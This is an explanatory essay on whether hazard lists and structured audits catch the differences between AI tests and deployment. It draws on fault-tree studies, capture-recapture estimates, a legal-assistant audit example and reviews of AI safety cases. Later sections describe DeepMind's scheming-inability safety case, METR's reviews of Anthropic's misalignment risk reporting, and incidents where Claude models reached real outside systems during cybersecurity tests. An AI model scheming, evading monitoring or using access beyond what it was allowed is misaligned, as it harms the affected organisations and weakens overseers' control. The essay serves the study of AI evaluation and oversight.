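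The experiment shows that people's estimates depended heavily on which causes they were shown. It doesn't show which group was closest to the truth, because nobody checked the estimates against real breakdowns. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. A short list may therefore make a system look safer than a long one would. The layout matters too, because splitting a branch in two made people think it was more important.

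*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to the "all other problems" branch. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may expect a credible tree to include everything important. The evidence supported the first two, and the third explained none of the underestimate. So warning evaluators that a list may be incomplete probably won't help much. Writing down their own causes before seeing anyone else's list might help more.

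### What professional analyses miss

The participants in these experiments judged a tree that someone else had drawn. Safety engineers build their own lists using established methods, so they might leave out less.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, checked four such methods against 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a databank. They judged which contributing factors engineers would have identified by applying each method to the whole plant.

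| Type of factor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnosis of what the process was doing. These percentages rest on the researchers' judgement of what an analysis would have found. They may also be too low for hazards in general, since a plant that had already fixed the obvious hazards would mostly have incidents caused by less obvious ones. Still, the pattern matters for AI because the Ontario firm's engineers may list most of the differences in software but miss how lawyers review memos when a deadline is close.

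In an earlier study, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had analysts examine the same object independently and attributed omissions partly to search procedures that work more like rules of thumb than algorithms. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, reports a case from this line of work in which the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, so experience doesn't guarantee a better list. In another case, analysts missed more than 40% of the hazards in one subsystem.

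Some engineers think a better method can make such a list complete. Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats a system as a set of control loops. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if a controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. The *STPA Handbook* presents the method as covering "all potential causal factors in losses".

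The evidence for STPA is mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), the two methods gave similar results for a car's collision-avoidance system.

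Neither study supports the handbook's claim, because a method can produce more items than other methods and still miss many, and neither study had a full list of the hazards to compare with. STPA's questions may well cover every way a command can be unsafe, but someone still has to think of the causes. For example, an analyst who has identified "the brake command comes too late" as unsafe has to know about a slow sensor to list it as a cause.

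### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Another way to look for omissions is to give several teams the same job. In the European project ASSURANCE (1998 to 2001), seven teams analysed the risks of one ammonia store. They received the same documents, had one site visit and chose their own methods. Their lists of accident scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events, as Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

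This is the best evidence that incomplete lists can be good enough. If every competent team finds the main hazards, the missing items may be minor. However, Lauridsen and colleagues limit the finding to the scenarios that matter for calculating the plant's overall risk. They warn against applying it to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and ways to prevent them. The project also left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where Suokas and Pyy found the largest gaps.

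The teams agreed on the main events, but their estimates of how often the same event would happen sometimes differed by four orders of magnitude. The final results also differed greatly in an earlier exercise with 11 teams, between 1988 and 1990, according to Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*.

An ammonia store is also easier to analyze than a language model. Everyone knows that the worst outcome is a large release of ammonia, and engineers know how tanks and pipes break. AI evaluators have less shared knowledge to lead them to similar lists. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that they could describe how complete the analyses were but could hardly measure it.

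### Estimating the share of failures still unseen

Statisticians have two simple methods for estimating what is missing. One uses a record of failures, and the other compares two lists.

I. J. Good published the method for failure records in 1953, crediting its central idea to Alan Turing. Suppose several firms that use the same legal assistant have pooled 120 incident reports and sorted them by type. Eighteen incidents are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen type is

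*N*<sub>1</sub>/*N* = 18/120 = 15%,

where *N* is the number of incidents and *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number that are the only one of their type.

This works because the next incident to arrive is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 120 and compared with the other 119. For 18 of the 120 incidents, none of the others has the same type, so the next incident has about an 18 in 120 chance of being a new type.

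The firms learn that about 15% of future incidents would be of types they haven't recorded, but not what those types are, how many there are or how much harm they would do. Failure types also don't match differences between test and deployment one to one, because one difference can cause several types of failure.

The estimate also depends on how the firms sort their reports. It is 0% if they record every incident as "defective memo", because no type then occurs only once, and 100% if they describe each incident so precisely that no two match. They need to choose a sorting rule before they count. A sensible rule would treat two incidents as the same type if the same test would have exposed both.

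The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones. Suppose the database supplier rebuilds its index, and a quarter of the next incidents come from new faults in it. All of those would be unseen types, as would 15% of the rest, so the true figure would be

25% + 0.15 × 75% ≈ 36%.

The firms can check for this with the records they have. They could use the first 80 incidents to predict how many of the next 40 will be of new types, then count how many are. If the prediction is too low, the deployment may be changing too fast for the method.

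### Comparing two lists

Evaluators can estimate the total number of differences by comparing two teams' lists, using a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and seeing how many of the animals in a second catch are tagged.

Suppose one team lists 30 relevant differences and another lists 24, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding everything else, its 24 items are 40% of the total, which is therefore 60. The general formula is

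*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m* = (30 × 24)/12 = 60,

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of shared items. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 differences, so they missed about 18.

Caseley and colleagues tried this on a British defence project in which two contractors competed to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Independent safety auditors matched the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end. A different auditor did the second comparison without seeing the first result. The halfway figures leave out some optional features that the project later dropped.

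| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed | 11.5 | 0.9 |

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. That is plausible, but the change of auditor may also have contributed, because matching hazards takes judgement. For example, one contractor listed "human error", while the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55, with nearly 4 hazards missed instead of 1.

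Even with perfect matching, the estimate is too low when the reviewers are similar. Suppose there are 60 relevant differences, 30 obvious and 30 obscure, and each team finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list has 30 items, and about 20 are on both. The formula gives a total of about 44. The teams have found about 40 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed 4 or 5, when they had actually missed about 20. The estimate is too low because both teams found most of the obvious items, which makes the overlap large even though they missed most of the obscure ones.

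Reviewers can also miss the same things. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, describes two teams that each missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios the other found. If the teams' omissions were independent, both would have missed about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the scenarios. But the consultancy considers such disagreements minor compared with the failure to analyse what can go wrong when a plant isn't running continuously, such as during start-up. It reports this gap in more than 80% of the thousands of analyses it has audited. If both teams skip start-up, comparing their findings won't reveal the omission, and the 0.25% estimate won't account for it.

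Reviewers with very different backgrounds create the opposite problem. An employment lawyer and a search engineer might list 30 and 24 differences with only 3 in common, which would imply a total of 240. That total is probably much too high, because the overlap is small only because they know about different things. The two hospital groups that listed 61 and 72 risks for the same blood-thinner service shared at most 30, which implies a total of at least 146, though their different methods may have inflated the figure. Evaluators who want a long list should still choose reviewers with different backgrounds, even though this makes it harder to estimate what the list leaves out.

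Capture-recapture also assumes that the total stays fixed. If the firm opens a second office or the developer adds a tool, new differences appear that neither team could have listed. For the law firm, an estimate of 18 missed items is best treated as a reason to keep looking, since the estimate would be too low if the reviewers were similar. An estimate of zero would be weak evidence that the list is complete.

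### Is "no credible doubt" a sensible aim?

Some evaluators accept that they can't prove a list is complete and aim instead to leave no credible doubt, as in Assurance 2.0, where the goal is "indefeasible confidence." Because people can invent far-fetched doubts forever, a team needs a rule for when to stop looking, and this one at least requires the team to search first.

Critics can object that people can't judge whether a doubt is credible until someone has thought of it. A team may have no credible doubts left because its system is safe or because it has run out of ideas, and it may not be able to tell which. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, so losing all of them at once might have seemed far-fetched. A single fire damaged all five because their control cables ran too close together.

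Experts are also poor judges of how much they don't know. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, suggests that an expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of what similar trees left out. Those memories are useful for familiar systems, but the fault tree for a new kind of system may have omissions that the expert has never seen.

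Defenders can rightly answer that every decision rests on the doubts people have thought of, and that waiting for a complete list would mean never acting. But the critics object to the confidence people draw from the list. "No credible doubt" is a reasonable rule for when to stop adding to a list, but it gives little reason to think that a surprise is unlikely.

For common failures, evaluators can estimate that chance without a complete list. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. That figure includes failures from causes the engineers never listed. The firm can score a random sample of final memos, and the defect rate will include the effects of differences nobody has named. This works much less well for very rare catastrophes, which a sample would probably miss. Evaluators therefore depend most on the list for these harms, even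 though this is where they know the least about what it omits.

Developers could settle much of this dispute by treating each list as a prediction. Before release, several teams would each list the differences that might cause failures, state whether any credible doubt remained, and estimate how many differences they had missed. After release, reviewers who hadn't seen the lists would trace each failure in a random sample of the system's outputs to its cause. They would then count the failures caused by differences that no team had listed.

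Evaluators could start to rely on the estimates of what was missing if those estimates were roughly right across many systems. If teams that declared no credible doubt had as many unlisted failures as teams that ran out of time, the declaration would be very weak evidence that a list was complete.

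## Do structured audits find what matters?

Evaluators who worry about gaps in their lists of differences can use a structured audit, in which every reviewer works through the same questions. Supporters think the questions help reviewers find differences they would otherwise miss. Sceptics think reviewers only write down what they already had in mind, and that a completed form makes the system look better examined than it is.

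Each side may be right about different parts of an audit form. When nobody can fill in a specific field, such as the version of the database index, reviewers have found a gap they might not have thought to look for. But in a field for "other differences that might matter", they can enter only what they have thought of.

### Reynolds's audit of the legal assistant

Reynolds has designed an audit specifically for claims that go beyond a test. He calls it a projectibility audit, after Goodman's term for whether a pattern in observed cases extends to unobserved ones. It has ten steps, which produce a record with thirteen fields. The main steps are:

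1. Write down a claim that observations could contradict.
2. Describe the test and the deployment in the same five fields.
3. List the differences that could defeat the claim, with a reason for each.
4. For each difference, name the evidence that would bear on it and who can collect that evidence.
5. Before seeing any results, fix the rule for calling the claim supported, defeated or unresolved.

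The claim about the Ontario firm is that fewer than 3% of its final memos will contain a substantive defect. Reynolds lists five things that could undermine this claim: irrelevant cases among the search results, the type of request, an updated index, a change of reviewer and a new model build. His hypothetical study tests the first two on 400 old requests, half about termination clauses and half about reasonable notice. The assistant drafts one memo for each request in the ordinary way, then a second with similar but legally irrelevant cases inserted near the top of the search results. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and blind scorers count the defects before and after review.

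A claim is supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and every citation in the final memos leads to a source. It is defeated if the lower bound is above 3% or if any citation in the final memos doesn't lead to a source. Otherwise, the claim is unresolved.

| Requests and search results | Defective drafts (of 200) | Defective final memos (of 200) | Bound on the defect rate | Citations leading nowhere | Status |
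|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 | 1 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 | 18 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The upper bound for *x* defects is the rate *p* at which the firm would see *x* or fewer defects only 5% of the time:

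Σ<sub>k≤x</sub> C(200, *k*) *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>200−k</sup> = 0.05.

If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 200 memos would contain at most one defect 1.6% of the time and at most two 5.9% of the time. A single memo therefore separates "supported" from "unresolved", and eight more sound memos would have brought the second bound under 3%. The firm can collect more altered cases, but it should fix the number in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding memos until the claim passed. The rule is also strict, since an assistant with a true defect rate of 1% would have at most one defect in 200 memos only about 40% of the time.

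Scoring the two request types separately clearly helps. Across both types, the ordinary memos have 19 defects in 400, or 4.75%, so a firm that looked only at that figure would have rejected a use that its own evidence supports. But the audit helped because somebody had already put "request type" on the list.

### What a completed form can leave out

The supported claim depends heavily on the reviewing lawyers, who removed 37 of the 38 defects (97%) in the termination-clause drafts. If they had removed 80%, about eight memos would have remained defective, a rate of 4%, and the claim would no longer be supported.

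The lawyers in such a study probably know that someone will score their work, but nobody will be scoring it in month four of ordinary use, when a deadline is close. Reynolds recognizes that workload and incentives affect review, and he suggests considering a later work period as one possible difference. Even so, a firm could complete all thirteen fields without recording that the same lawyers may become less careful.

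He says that "completing the declaration doesn't confer warrant". A firm can fill in every field even if its list of controlling cases is poor or its assumptions are implausible. He considers filling in and comparing the fields largely clerical work that software could help with. Finding plausible defeaters and judging the quality of the scoring standard still take expertise, and he expects these tasks to account for much of the cost.

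A firm can also narrow a failing claim until it passes. If the memos fail, it can honestly fall back on offering only search suggestions for reasonable-notice requests, provided it planned this in advance. It can't pick out the requests that went well in the failed sample and write a new claim around them. But the form doesn't prevent it from making the claim very narrow from the start.

Nobody has tested the audit against what happens in deployment. Reynolds invented the legal results to illustrate the three verdicts, and his simulations show only that different statistics can disagree.

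### Six reviewers and one safety case

Better evidence comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026), which examines a real safety argument, Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human to cause such harm, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked them.

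Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They followed the Assurance 2.0 framework, which records challenges to an argument as defeaters. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked its scope and logic, built a model of the system, worked out four ways the system could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

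The reviewers couldn't compare the test with the deployment because DeepMind's paper left the deployed system largely undescribed. It didn't specify whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. It also didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search. A fixed set of fields is very good at exposing such omissions.

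The reviewers also separated what the tests showed from what DeepMind wanted to conclude. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not robustly show stealth at the level of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two judgements about situational awareness.

By looking for counter-examples, the reviewers found an objection they would probably have missed by filling in a form. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Nobody had to be stealthy, because one bad change got through a privileged channel. Their other main example is weaker, because the software error at the trading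 firm Knight Capital in 2012 cost more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

It is less clear how much the procedure contributed to these findings. According to an appendix, the six reviewers' first notes, once combined, already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. When the team returned to those notes at the end, it found several significant points that the structured work had not pursued. For instance, reviewers had noted that DeepMind considered whether the model could scheme but not whether it tended to, and that it treated the ability as all or nothing.

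This suggests that experienced readers found much of what mattered before the structured analysis began, and that the analysis then lost some of it. But the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so their first reading already reflected the framework. The later work also turned loosely stated doubts into arguments that DeepMind could answer. The two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence, however, found that exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

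The team concluded that its method enabled it to find important concerns. This isn't an independent judgement, because Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0. There was also no second team that spent four person-months reading the case without the framework, for comparison.

### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor also needs something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or falsify.

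Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly answers this objection. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. But it is hard to name an observation that would contradict the claim that some catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the dangers well enough. Every other claim depends on this one, yet it takes up about two of the section's more than 65 pages.

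In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

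Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who audited only the public report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, even with a perfect checklist. The METR reviewers also had incomplete access. They could read what Anthropic had written internally, but could not examine the underlying records for differences that its staff had overlooked.

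METR has had better access at other times. When it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it had both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, so it could see what had been removed. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October and November reviews covered different sections, so we can't tell from their findings how much the extra access contributed.

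Preparing for an audit can uncover problems before the auditor has looked at anything. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

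The fourth incident came to light because METR's review gave someone a reason to put together a more complete set of records. Finding it didn't require imagining a new kind of failure. The benefit was clerical, but it uncovered a real break-in that Anthropic's own investigation had missed.

### When the audit itself is broken

An auditor with full access can still run a faulty check. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studied perturbation audits, in which evaluators alter test questions and see whether the score changes only when it should. The Ontario firm does something similar when it adds irrelevant cases to the search results.

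The researchers audited five safety benchmarks using two small open models, with 200 items per benchmark. They recorded mistakes in their own software that a reader could not have detected from the reported numbers. They sorted these into five types, one with three variants, for a total of seven mistakes. Five of the seven are below.

| Mistake | What the numbers suggested | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
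| A change to the answer labels never reached the program that scored the model | Relabelling has no effect | The model received the same question each time |
| The software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | Changes of format affect the model | They affected how many answers the software could read |
| The software treated the stereotyped sentence as the right answer | A fairness score of 99% | The model almost always preferred the stereotype |
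| The right answers always came first | A perfect score | A preference for the first option would inflate the score |
| The scorer looked only at the 50 likeliest next tokens (pieces of text), which often included neither answer | Rewording has exactly no effect | The scorer was falling back on a default answer |

Li and colleagues introduced the last mistake while repairing the first, and noticed it only because they checked the detailed scores behind individual results after a rerun. A reviewer who read only the final figures would have had no reason to suspect any of these problems, and might have taken a change of exactly zero as a sign of stability.

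They then drew up a six-point checklist for such audits. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed, but none could have, because two of the six checks were only proposals. The result is therefore not evidence about the benchmarks. This is also one small case study, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are elsewhere.

The firm could easily make the first mistake. Suppose the assistant re-sorts its search results and drops the inserted cases before the model sees them. The drafts would be about as good as without the alteration, and the firm would record, in good faith, that irrelevant cases do no harm. To catch this, someone has to read the text the model received for a few of the altered requests.

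Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a history of the errors they found in their own audits, including how they discovered each one and how much it changed the results. This is sensible, because without such a history readers can't tell a careful audit from one in which nobody looked for errors. But the history is also another form to fill in, and an auditor who never inspects the raw outputs will have no errors to record.

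### The Nimrod safety case

Safety engineers argued about paperwork long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model. In September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, prepared mostly by BAE Systems, should have identified this danger.

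Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Neither the Ministry of Defence's project team nor QinetiQ, its independent adviser, corrected this. Blank fields help only if they are read by someone with the authority to stop the process.

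In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, makes the more general criticism that a required format doesn't correct confirmation bias, because people can fill it with favourable evidence. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting while they can still change the design. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

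Defenders can reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have people close to the aircraft write them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases". He also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. This is a fair defence of the method, but if its defenders blame every failure on bad execution, no failure can count as evidence against it.

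A better reply is that a structured review can incorporate Leveson's advice. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues adopted it when they set out to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy. Leveson herself has praised SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that relies on strict records and frequent audits. The Navy set it up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, and has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. SUBSAFE concentrates on keeping water out and recovering from flooding, so its auditors know which failures they are trying to prevent, while evaluators of a new AI system often don't.

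Leveson's complaint about missing evidence still stands, although it applies to STPA as well.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules are likely to produce many more such records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, among other duties, but as Li and colleagues note, it doesn't require any particular academic benchmark. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

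The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to rigorous evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The Code suggests that companies can demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real-world conditions and how varied it is.

This would help with the problem in DeepMind's safety case, because a developer has to describe the deployment before documenting how a test differs from it. But the Code gives no method for deciding which differences matter. A developer could accurately list a hundred harmless ones and omit the one that will cause trouble. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to reveal unexpected behaviour, and provides for independent outside evaluators. Either may do more to find that difference, though the evaluators would need enough access.

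### A comparison that would settle the question

Reynolds suggests comparing evaluators who use his audit with those who don't, to see whether using it leads them to make different decisions, detect more failures or revise their claims. The DeepMind review shows that such a study would have to separate the effect of the form from the effects of how much time reviewers spend and how determined they are to find fault.

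Researchers could test whether structured audits find what matters by randomly assigning reviewers with similar expertise to four groups. Two groups would check whether a system is safe, and two would try to show that it isn't. In each pair, one group would use a structured audit and the other would choose its own approach. All four groups would have the same documents and number of hours.

All reviewers would first read the case freely and hand in their doubts before seeing the form. The researchers could then count the differences that reviewers listed only afterwards. The groups without a form would spend the same extra time on the case, because people may notice more on a second reading. The DeepMind team revisited its early doubts in a similar way, but it had already studied the framework and had no comparison group.

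The study should use systems that are about to be deployed. After several months, investigators who didn't know which group had written which list would trace a sample of failures to their causes. The main result would be the share of harmful failures that a reviewer's list would have led someone to test for. The researchers should count blank fields separately, since a form will almost certainly expose more of them. They should also record how many harmless differences each group flagged, because testing those takes time.

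Planting known differences in the systems would be quicker than waiting for real failures, but it would measure only whether reviewers find the kinds of differences the researchers had thought of.

A full-scale study of thirty systems, with four reviews each and four person-months per review, would take 40 person-years. A smaller study with the same number of reviews, each taking one person two days, would take 240 working days if it used small applications like the firm's. Its results might not hold for frontier safety cases, so researchers should repeat it on at least a few of those.

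If reviewers with the form anticipate more of the later failures than reviewers without it, whichever goal they were given, the form helps uncover differences and is worth the time it takes. If reviewers who tried to show that the system was unsafe do equally well with and without the form, their goal matters more than the form. If the form only reveals blank fields, developers should keep it short and leave the remaining time for review by people who know the work.
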